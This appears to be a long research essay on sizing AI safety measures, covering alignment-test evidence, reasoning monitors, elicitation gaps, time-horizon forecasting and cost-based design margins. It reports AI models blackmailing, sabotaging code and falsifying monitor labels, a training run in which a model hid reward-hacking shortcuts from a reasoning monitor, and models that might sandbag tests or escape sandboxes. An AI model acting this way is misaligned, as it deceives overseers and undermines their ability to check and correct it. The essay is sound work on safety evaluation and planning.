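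Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses cut blackmail from 22 percent to 15 percent, and that adding the ethical reasoning behind the responses cut it to 3 percent. It also reports that three million tokens of advice (a token is a word or part of one) achieved as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test.

The result for advice is the closest thing alignment training has to a proof load, because the model behaved well in a kind of situation its training had not covered. The model trained on test-like cases may have scored just as well, but its score is weak evidence of how much margin it has. A developer who reports a test result should therefore also report how closely the training resembled the test.

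Evidence from the end of 2026 is less encouraging. Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed only that some training carries over to one dissimilar situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels for monitoring AI. A good score on a blackmail test would not have ruled out any of these behaviours.

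Later training may also undo the gains. In its work on having AI researchers repair alignment failures, Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers now use a great deal of such training, so they should rerun the alignment tests afterward.

A perfect score is weak evidence if it comes from only a few trials. If a model misbehaves in none of 20 independent trials, its true misbehaviour rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 100 trials, the upper limit is 3 percent. Both figures apply only to situations like those in the test, and assume that the model doesn't behave better because it recognises a test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test designed as a trap can expose a misaligned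 model but can never provide strong evidence that a model is aligned, because a sophisticated misaligned model might notice the trap.

### When the reading improves and the margin shrinks

Many developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This is useful only while the model writes down what they are looking for. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this went wrong. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high mark without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

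During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the answers that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone monitoring the model by those words would have concluded that the training was working. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

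If the features in the answers give a rough count of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. The number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46, so the monitor missed about four times as many.

This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. But in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

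The penalty distorted the measurement used to detect the problem. The remedy is to keep at least one measurement out of training and compare it with the others. Google's researchers could spot the false reading because they also examined the answers. If they had looked only at the reasoning, they would have recorded a growing margin even though the monitor was getting worse.

Written reasoning can become less informative without any penalty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor tested on an older model may therefore have less to read on a newer one, and Anthropic's interpretability team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity instead. Cheng's example of a load that nobody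 knew to measure is Gemini 3.1 Pro's unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. No test for that ability existed when Google released the model.

### Underestimating the load

Measuring a margin also requires an accurate figure for the load, and tests of a model's ability tend to give a figure that is too low. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do with better tools or prompting. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from security testing. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the flaws of one type in a benchmark. When researchers gave the same model better software, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

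If a company had sized a sandbox to the first result, it would have estimated the load at a small fraction of its true value. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one, because testers can't tell whether they have found the best way to use the model. This seems logically right, but engineers can't know the weight of the heaviest lorry that will ever cross a bridge either, so the practical question is how large an allowance to make.

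For misuse, the allowance depends on who the attackers are. Testers need only draw out as much capability as the attackers could, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Testers may well outdo amateurs, but probably not a government with large resources, and they lose most of their advantage if the attackers have the model's weights. A misaligned model is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no tester has found, or deliberately do badly on the test.

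A company can estimate part of the allowance by retesting last year's model with the best current tools and comparing the result with its recorded score at release. If the retest score is 50% higher, the new model's score probably needs a similar correction. The gap will differ between skills, so a figure from software engineering may be of little use for hacking. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later ones might need less help from outside software, although they were very unsure.

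The opposite error is also possible. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than benchmark tasks.

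The right figure for a safety measure depends on what a model would have to do to defeat it. Escaping a sandbox is more like a benchmark task, because the goal is clear and the model can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. Deceiving a company's staff for months is much messier. Dividing every load by 33 based on Naam's comparison would be risky, particularly as an attacker may need only one success and can tolerate many failures.

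### Tests that models have outgrown

A test loses most of its value as an upper bound once a model can do nearly everything in it. METR (2026) says that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours.

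The interval is so wide because a model's limit is estimated from where it begins to fail, and only a few tasks are left that the model can't do. One more success or failure therefore changes the estimate greatly, and if the model solved every task, the estimate would have no upper limit. The human times for several of the long tasks were also guesses, because nobody had timed a person doing them.

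The hypothetical checker with a 48-hour limit seemed to have a fourfold margin over a 12-hour model. At the upper end of this interval, the checker's safety factor would be 0.7, so it would already be inadequate.

Kinniment and colleagues report that METR has since added harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours. But long tasks take a lot of work to build. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and models might become too capable for the tasks to measure before the timing was finished. Cotra doubts that researchers can keep making tasks that are long enough to measure the best models. She also wonders whether very long tasks are any harder than shorter ones, since most projects that take months are collections of shorter jobs. If they aren't harder, a model that can manage two weeks of work might be able to manage a year of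 it, and hours would stop being a sensible unit for the load.

The scale is also uneven lower down. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Elsewhere the relationship is close to a straight line. This is fairly good news for anyone measuring a margin today, because current models are well past the flat stretch, and each further doubling adds roughly the same difficulty up to the length of the longest tasks. There is no evidence on whether that pattern continues for longer tasks.

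When a test is close to saturation, a company should treat its result as a lower bound on the load and look for the upper bound elsewhere. It can give the model a few much harder tasks, because repeated failure is informative even if there are too few tasks for a precise score. It can also test the safety measure directly. If a checker catches flaws that the current model planted with ample time and the help of skilled engineers, it has shown some margin over the model working alone, whatever the model's time horizon.

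### Reporting a range

Because of all these errors, a company can't honestly report its margin as a single number, but it can find a range by estimating the lowest and highest plausible values of both capacity and load. The checker can again serve as an example, with invented figures.

The company decides what counts as failure before anyone sees a result. Here the checker fails if it misses more than 5 percent of planted flaws. Engineers then raise the load in steps by planting new flaws in code from harder and harder tasks. The checker passes on 24-hour tasks and fails on 72-hour tasks, with nothing tested in between, so its capacity is somewhere between 24 and 72 hours.

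The model's measured time horizon is 12 hours, with an interval from 8 to 20. When the company retested its previous model with better tools, that model's time horizon rose by half. The same correction raises the top of the interval to 30 hours, so the load is somewhere between 8 and 30 hours.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacity of the checker** | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| **Load from the model** | 8 hours | 30 hours |
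| **Safety factor** | 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8 | 72 ÷ 8 = 9 |

The bottom of the range is the lowest capacity divided by the highest load, and the top is the highest capacity divided by the lowest load. The checker may already be too weak, even though the central figures give a seemingly comfortable factor of about 4 (48 hours divided by 12).

Until it has a better figure, the company should act on the low one, for example by having people read the most sensitive code. It can also use the range to choose its next test. If the checker passes on 48-hour tasks, the low figure rises to 48 ÷ 30, or 1.6. If the company instead measures the model more precisely and finds that the highest plausible load is 18 hours, the low figure rises only to 24 ÷ 18, or 1.3. Testing the checker is the better choice if the two tests cost about the same and the company thinks a pass is reasonably likely.

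Capacity is unlikely to be at its lowest when load is at its highest, so this range is deliberately cautious. The company should record how it arrived at each end of the range so that no other team adds a second allowance for better tools.

Alignment training has no such ratio, because nobody can measure the distance between situations in hours. The company can still order its tests, starting with situations that resemble the training, then moving to unfamiliar ones, long tasks, and the same tests after further training. It would then report the hardest stage at which the model behaved well, the number of trials at that stage, and the first stage at which it did not behave well. If the model passed every stage, the report should say that the upper end of the range is unknown.

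## Forecasting growth and correcting for past errors

A company that knows how much margin its checker has today still has to estimate how long that margin will last by forecasting how fast models will improve. Planners of railways, roads and power stations have made forecasts of this kind for decades, and researchers have compared enough of them with what happened to show how they go wrong.

### Railways, roads and power stations

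In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2005) compared forecast and actual traffic for 27 railways and 183 roads in 14 countries. Nine in ten of the rail forecasts were too high, and on average the railways carried about 51 percent fewer passengers than forecast.

Some of the road forecasts were too high and others too low. Actual traffic was on average about 10 percent above the forecast, but half the forecasts were wrong by more than 20 percent and a quarter by more than 40 percent. Neither kind of forecast became more accurate over the 30 years the sample covered.

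Planners mostly blamed errors in road forecasts on technical difficulties, such as predicting how many trips people would make and where new houses and businesses would be built. They blamed errors in railway forecasts on uncertainty about where passengers would travel and on deliberate slanting. A city that wants national funding for a railway has a reason to forecast full trains. The lack of improvement in the forecasts fits deliberate slanting, because honest forecasters who kept overestimating would probably have learned to lower their estimates. In an AI company, the incentive would push the other way, because a team that would have to pay for a stronger checker has a reason to forecast slow growth.

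American electricity planners went wrong mainly by assuming that past growth would continue. For decades before 1973, US demand grew by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it every ten years. Growth then slowed sharply as the oil crisis raised prices, but utilities lowered their ten-year forecasts only a little each year, so one forecast after another was too high. Utilities sold about 1,700 terawatt-hours in 1973 and about 2,150 in 1983, when 7 percent growth would have brought sales to about 3,400. By then they had started building power stations for demand that never came, including nuclear plants in Washington State.

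From about 2007 demand hardly grew, and planners came to expect that too. In 2022 US utilities expected peak demand to rise by about 24 gigawatts over five years, according to the consulting firm Grid Strategies. By November 2025 they expected a rise of 166 gigawatts, the largest part of it from data centres. Grid Strategies suspected that this was now too high, because it exceeded what data-centre market analysts expected. In January 2026 the US Energy Information Administration forecast that total demand would grow by 1 percent that year and 3 percent in 2027, which would complete the strongest four years of growth since 2000.

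So the same industry's forecasts were too high for years and later too low. Both times, it extended a trend after the conditions behind it had changed. A planner who had learned from the 1970s to always forecast below the trend would have done even worse in 2022.

### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting corrects a new forecast by the errors of similar forecasts in the past. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people planning a project concentrate on its particular details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg developed the idea into a procedure for public works. The planner collects old forecasts for similar projects, divides each actual result by its forecast, and sorts the resulting ratios from lowest to highest. The correction is then

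corrected forecast = new forecast × r

where r is one of the ratios on the list. The middle ratio gives an even chance that the truth will turn out higher or lower. A planner who can't afford to be caught short chooses a higher one.

The British Department for Transport adopted the method for construction costs in 2004. A rail promoter had to add 40 percent to the estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance. For roads the additions were 15 and 32 percent.

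Designers should size a safety measure using the upper end of the range of past forecast errors, because the measure fails when capability grows faster than forecast. Suppose a company has made 20 forecasts of the best model's time horizon a year ahead, and in 16 of them the outcome was no more than 1.8 times the forecast. If its latest forecast is 30 hours, designing for 54 hours (1.8 times 30) gives it roughly an 80 percent chance that the measure will be strong enough.

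The company in this invented example has 20 past forecasts, all of the same kind. Real AI developers have far fewer, and their first difficulty is deciding what counts as a past error.

### METR's time-horizon trend

The best-known forecast of AI capability is a line that METR drew in March 2025. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months and had reached a little under an hour. Anyone can turn such a trend into a forecast:

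H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the time horizon now, t is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. Starting from one hour in March 2025, with a doubling time of seven months, the formula gives about 7 hours for November 2026, 20 months later.

That November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reached up to 27 hours and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The forecast was too low by a factor of almost 4. On the March 2025 trend, models would have reached 27 hours in about December 2027, 13 months later than they did. A company that had sized its checker to last 33 months on that trend would have had only 20.

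The error depends on how much of the past the forecaster used. Bloom and colleagues had already noticed that growth might have sped up in 2024. With a doubling time of four months instead of seven, the formula gives 32 hours, quite close to what METR found. But in March 2025 there was little evidence for a faster trend, and part of it may have come from the way time horizons were measured. Around 2023 and 2024, models passed through the flat stretch that Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes, so their time horizons could have risen sharply without an equally large gain in ability.

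The signs were stronger by early 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on METR's January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure METR reported ten months later. The estimate rested on only six data points. The article also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation, but METR's results showed no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

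METR also changed its tasks during those 20 months, so the 27-hour and original one-hour figures come from different tests. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. METR (2026) found that the long-run doubling time remained 196 days, although it had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. In May, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

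Combining time horizons measured on different sets of tasks can give a badly wrong growth rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Treating that figure and November's 27 hours as one series would give a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's figure. The change of tasks and the very wide interval around the 12-hour estimate explain this difference better than a slowdown that METR missed.

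*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on the human completion times for its tasks. METR treats each of these times as known exactly, even when only a few people finished the task or the time was a guess. In every version of the reanalysis, the time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The time horizons were much less stable, and would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another.

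This is reassuring about the growth rate but less so about the size of the forecast error. If the human times for the new, long tasks alone were too high by a factor of 2.3, the true time horizon in November would be about 12 hours, and the March 2025 forecast would have been too low by a factor of only 1.6. If those times were instead too low by a factor of 2.3, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of more than 8. ErnestScribbler also mentions that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time. Testing for this would require data that METR has not published.

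### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in the hope that developers would use the measure for shared safety standards. He acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. The losses cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to them and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

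A company that relied on the old rate of 0.022 a year would have seriously overestimated how long its oversight tests would cover its new models. If it had tested its oversight on models with a loss up to 0.05 lower than its current model's, it would have expected that margin to last 27 months, but at 0.156 a year the margin would have lasted less than four.

Whether the new rate will last depends on what caused it. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power to spare. If so, much of the drop in loss is catching up, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but treats it as the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

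Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces, which came with GPT-4o in 2024. That change could distort the slope of the earlier line, but it could hardly have caused a drop that began in 2026.

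The strongest reason for caution is that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index departed from its trend when OpenAI's loss did. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December 2026 that this discrepancy could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

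Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models could therefore improve a great deal before 2026 while their loss barely changed. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart, differed little in loss. A forecaster who watched only loss would have wrongly concluded first that progress had nearly stopped in those years, and then that it had sped up sharply. The sevenfold error is a real error about loss, but it would be a mistake to apply the same factor to forecasts of what models can do.

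### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of the company's own trend. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a line through the scores of eight leading models up to Opus 4.6 on the company's capability index rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line. Dividing the excess by the slope gives the lead in time:

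5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. A sandbox designer should use the seven-month estimate, because a model would have to exploit flaws to escape. But the designer of a filter against requests for biological weapons can't assume that either finding applies.

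Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about 1 point above the old line, reaching that score about one month earlier than the line predicted. A company that used only the Opus models would have seen no jump. The jump was still real, since Mythos Preview remained the stronger model, so a forecast must specify which models it covers. If a company runs Opus 4.7, its checker has to withstand Opus 4.7, while a filter or sandbox may have to withstand attackers using the strongest model they can get.

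The steepness of the new trend, if there was one, was also unclear. Anthropic tried placing the break in the line at different models. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The new slope after the later break depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview itself.

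A forecast based on the larger factor would have been far too high. If the time horizon had been doubling every four months, growth 4.3 times as fast would make it double about once a month. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, nine doublings would give more than 6,000 hours by November, or about three years of full-time work. METR's figure for public models was 27 hours. Changed tasks and stronger unreleased models could not account for a gap that large. Giving the newest model too much weight would have been the larger mistake here, unlike after 1973, when electricity planners gave the newest data too little.

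### Forecasters' revisions in 2026

Individual forecasters had the same trouble. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She allowed for the possibility that growth had sped up, and her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

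Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast had been much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is very close to her original median and far below her revised forecast.

Cotra's two forecasts show how a reasonable correction can overshoot. The estimate that prompted her revision was too imprecise to show how far the January forecast had missed. Calling the revision simply a mistake would still be too harsh, because METR's new tasks differ from the ones she had in mind, some weeks of the year remained, and she had said that the evidence from February was noisy.

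A larger revision came in November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts when AI will reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher. The update defines this roughly as the point where a company would rather depend entirely on automated researchers than on the best human research team working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Now all of the forecasters think it will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

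The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of a factor that high by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

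When an outcome that unlikely occurs, the model behind the forecast is probably flawed. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw but reached no firm conclusion. In the meantime, they corrected the forecast by discarding all the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required the simulations to match an estimated factor of 1.2 for May 2026, the median date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

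Like reference-class forecasting, this method uses a past miss to adjust the next forecast. It differs in that it depends heavily on the accuracy of a single estimate, which outsiders cannot check well. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, drew more limited conclusions from the same report. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, because it is better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He only moderately changed his estimate of how likely progress is to keep accelerating after that. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress.

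In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that the acceleration at Anthropic is a new phenomenon. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models went through a similar change only in late 2025. Perhaps each company sped up once, for the same reason. If so, forecasters should adopt the faster rate but not expect it to keep rising. But if AI is speeding up its own development, as METR thinks, the current rate will soon be too low as well.

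### Whether the errors share a direction

The table sets the forecasts beside the results. The comparisons in hours use METR's figures despite the changes in its tasks.

| Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues' trend: 7 hours by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Too low by a factor of almost 4 |
| OpenAI's loss to keep falling by 0.022 a year | 0.156 a year since February 2026 | Too slow by a factor of 7 |
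| Anthropic's index trend, for Mythos Preview | 5.8 points higher | Five months late |
| Anthropic's index trend, for Opus 4.7 | 1 point higher | One month late |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24 hours by the end of the year | Up to 27 hours by November | About right |
| Cotra, March 2026: over 100 hours by the end of the year | Up to 27 hours by November | Probably too high |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026: under 4 percent for a speed-up of 1.7 by November | METR's estimate implies 1.7 | Too low |

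Most of the errors, and nearly all of the large ones, are underestimates. If forecasts were equally likely to miss in either direction, five independent misses would all fall on the same side about 6 percent of the time, so five on one side would be fairly good evidence that forecasts tend to err in that direction. But these misses overlap a great deal, because METR's trend, Anthropic's index and the speed-up of AI research all partly reflect the same improvement in the same few companies' models. The record may contain only two or three separate surprises, and three would all fall on the same side a quarter of the time by chance.

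A reference class built from forecasts that people remember will contain too many large misses, because these attract more attention than accurate forecasts. For example, Mythos Preview prompted articles about whether AI progress had permanently accelerated, while Opus 4.7's return to the trend attracted much less notice.

Some forecasts have also been too high, especially for practical work. Naam compares the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, with the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the scenario's time horizons are more than 100 times as long as those observed at either company. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. These comparisons set benchmark tasks against much messier ones, so they do not show that METR's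 trend is wrong, but they do show that whether a forecast is too high or too low can depend on what is being predicted.

Growth also varies by the kind of skill. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis, it found acceleration in three of four capability measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change.

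To test models' judgement, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly above its standard for this task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

Past forecasting errors therefore matter most for safety measures that must withstand skills computers can check, such as escaping from a sandbox or writing code that hides a flaw from an automatic test. A company should expect forecasts of those skills to be too low more often than too high. There is much less reason to apply the same correction to persuasion, or to managing a long deception among people, because nobody has a comparable record for those skills.

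### How large a correction the record can support

A simple rule shows how little can be learned from a short record. Suppose a company has n past forecast errors, and the next error is the same kind of thing, drawn from the same source. Each of the n + 1 errors is then equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the next one exceeds every previous one is

1 / (n + 1)

With 19 past errors, the chance is 5 percent. With four, it is 20 percent.

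METR's time horizons go back to 2019, which is only long enough for four separate periods of 20 months. A company that sized its measure for the worst error in those four periods would still have a one in five chance that the next error was worse. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, it would need almost 32 years of records. The rule also assumes that the future resembles the past, and that assumption would fail if AI began to speed up its own development.

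Shorter forecasts produce more errors to learn from, and the errors are smaller. Suppose a forecaster expects a doubling time of seven months and the true one is 3.6 months. After 20 months, the forecast is too low by a factor of 6.5. After four months, it is too low by a factor of 1.45, which an ordinary margin could absorb. A company should therefore forecast only as far ahead as the time it needs to build and test a replacement measure. If it forecasts less far ahead than that, a warning will come too late to have the replacement ready.

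The correction is also easier to apply in months. METR's March 2025 trend implied that reaching a time horizon of 27 hours would take 33 months. It took 20, about 0.6 of the forecast time. If a current model has a time horizon of 12 hours, the checker with a 48-hour limit has a margin of two doublings. At seven months per doubling, that margin lasts 14 months, or a little over 8 after multiplying by 0.6.

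A company that starts from METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months gets about 7 months without any correction. It should not automatically multiply that by 0.6, because the newer doubling time already includes the acceleration that made the old forecast wrong. Doing so would give a little over 4 months, and would assume that growth will exceed the trend again by as much as it did before.

Some arguments favor that bet. METR believes AI is already responsible for most of the recent speed-up, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing. Opus 4.7, Cotra's revision, and the possibility that reinforcement learning gave each company a single boost count against the bet. Since the evidence does not settle the question, it seems reasonable to treat 7 months as the central estimate for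 this checker and 4 months as a date on which it could plausibly fail, without claiming to know how likely that is.

Companies could improve on this with fairly little effort by keeping a record of their own forecasts. Every four months, someone outside the team that maintains a safety measure could forecast what the next models will be able to do, with a range, and later record what happened. The tests should stay the same between forecast and result, even if the company also adds harder ones. After two years, the company would have six forecast errors for each skill. That is a small sample, but it would cover the capabilities that the company's own measures have to withstand, and it would include the forecasts that turned out right.

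## Weighing too little protection against too much

A company whose last safety measure became inadequate sooner than expected will be tempted to make the next one as strong as it can. Public utilities in the American Northwest gave in to a similar temptation in the 1970s, when they feared an electricity shortage. Their joint agency, the Washington Public Power Supply System, began building five nuclear reactors but finished only one.

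The agency estimated the cost of all five reactors at $5 billion in 1975 and $24 billion in 1981, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body. By then, 45 percent of the money it borrowed for reactors 4 and 5 went to interest. It abandoned those two in January 1982 and stopped work on reactors 1 and 3 when they were 65 and 76 percent complete. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign the contracts meant to pay for reactors 4 and 5. Two months later the agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

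The bondholders eventually got back about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. Time's *Whoops! A $2 Billion Blunder* reported that thousands of them lost savings. Electricity customers paid for the other three reactors. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that supplies much of the region's power, had backed the debt for those reactors, and between 1979 and 1983 it raised its rates more than sixfold to cover the costs. In 2020 it was still paying $87 million a year for the two that never produced electricity.

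The demand forecasts were far too high, but the utilities also ignored a cheaper way to protect themselves. In July 1976, the month 88 of them signed up for reactors 4 and 5, consultants told Bonneville that saving electricity could cost as little as one-sixth as much as generating it in new reactors. Bonneville withheld the study until October. A study commissioned by Seattle had reached a similar conclusion, and the city stayed out.

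Montreal's second airport was a mistake of the same kind. In 1969 the Canadian government expropriated nearly 40,000 hectares, much of it farmland, because planners expected the existing airport at Dorval to be full by 1985. The new airport, Mirabel, opened in October 1975 and never handled much more than 3 million passengers a year. For two decades, international flights had to use Mirabel while most domestic flights stayed at Dorval, so passengers connecting between them had to travel by road, and many airlines preferred Toronto. Mirabel's last passenger flight left in October 2004. It still handles cargo, while Dorval served 22.4 million passengers in 2025.

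Taxpayers paid for the construction, and the farmers lost their land. In December 2006, 37 years after the expropriation, the government announced it would return another 4,450 hectares.

### The newsvendor rule

Planners can't avoid every shortage and every surplus, but they can compare what each would cost. The standard method takes its name from a newsvendor who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let Cu be the cost of being one paper short and Co the cost of having one too many. Suppose the newsvendor has already decided on Q papers and is considering one more. The extra paper saves Cu if demand turns out to be greater than Q, and wastes Co if it doesn't. If F(Q) is the probability that demand is Q or less, the extra paper is worth buying as long as

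Cu × (1 − F(Q)) > Co × F(Q)

The newsvendor should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens at

F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

If a missed sale costs as much as an unsold paper, the right side is one half, and the newsvendor should buy enough for the median day. If a missed sale costs 99 times as much, the right side is 0.99, and the newsvendor should buy enough for all but the busiest 1 percent of days.

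The same rule can size the checker that reads a model's code. Take again the forecast of a 30-hour time horizon with an 80 percent chance of no more than 54 hours, and suppose that the result is equally likely to be above or below 30. If the logarithm of the forecast error follows a bell curve, the rule gives these design loads:

| Cost of one hour short, compared with one hour over | Percentile to build for | Design load |
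|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 30 hours |
| 4 times | 80th | 54 hours |
| 9 times | 90th | 73 hours |
| 99 times | 99th | 152 hours |
| 999 times | 99.9th | 260 hours |

A company that thinks shortfalls are 99 times as bad as excess should therefore build for about five times its central forecast. If the true ratio is 999, about ten times as high, it needs only about 70 percent more than that.

The shape of the curve matters more. A distribution with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) can match the first one at 30 and 54 hours and still put the 99th percentile at about 460 hours. Twenty past forecasts would do little to distinguish the two curves. Engineers have the same difficulty with rare, very weak planks.

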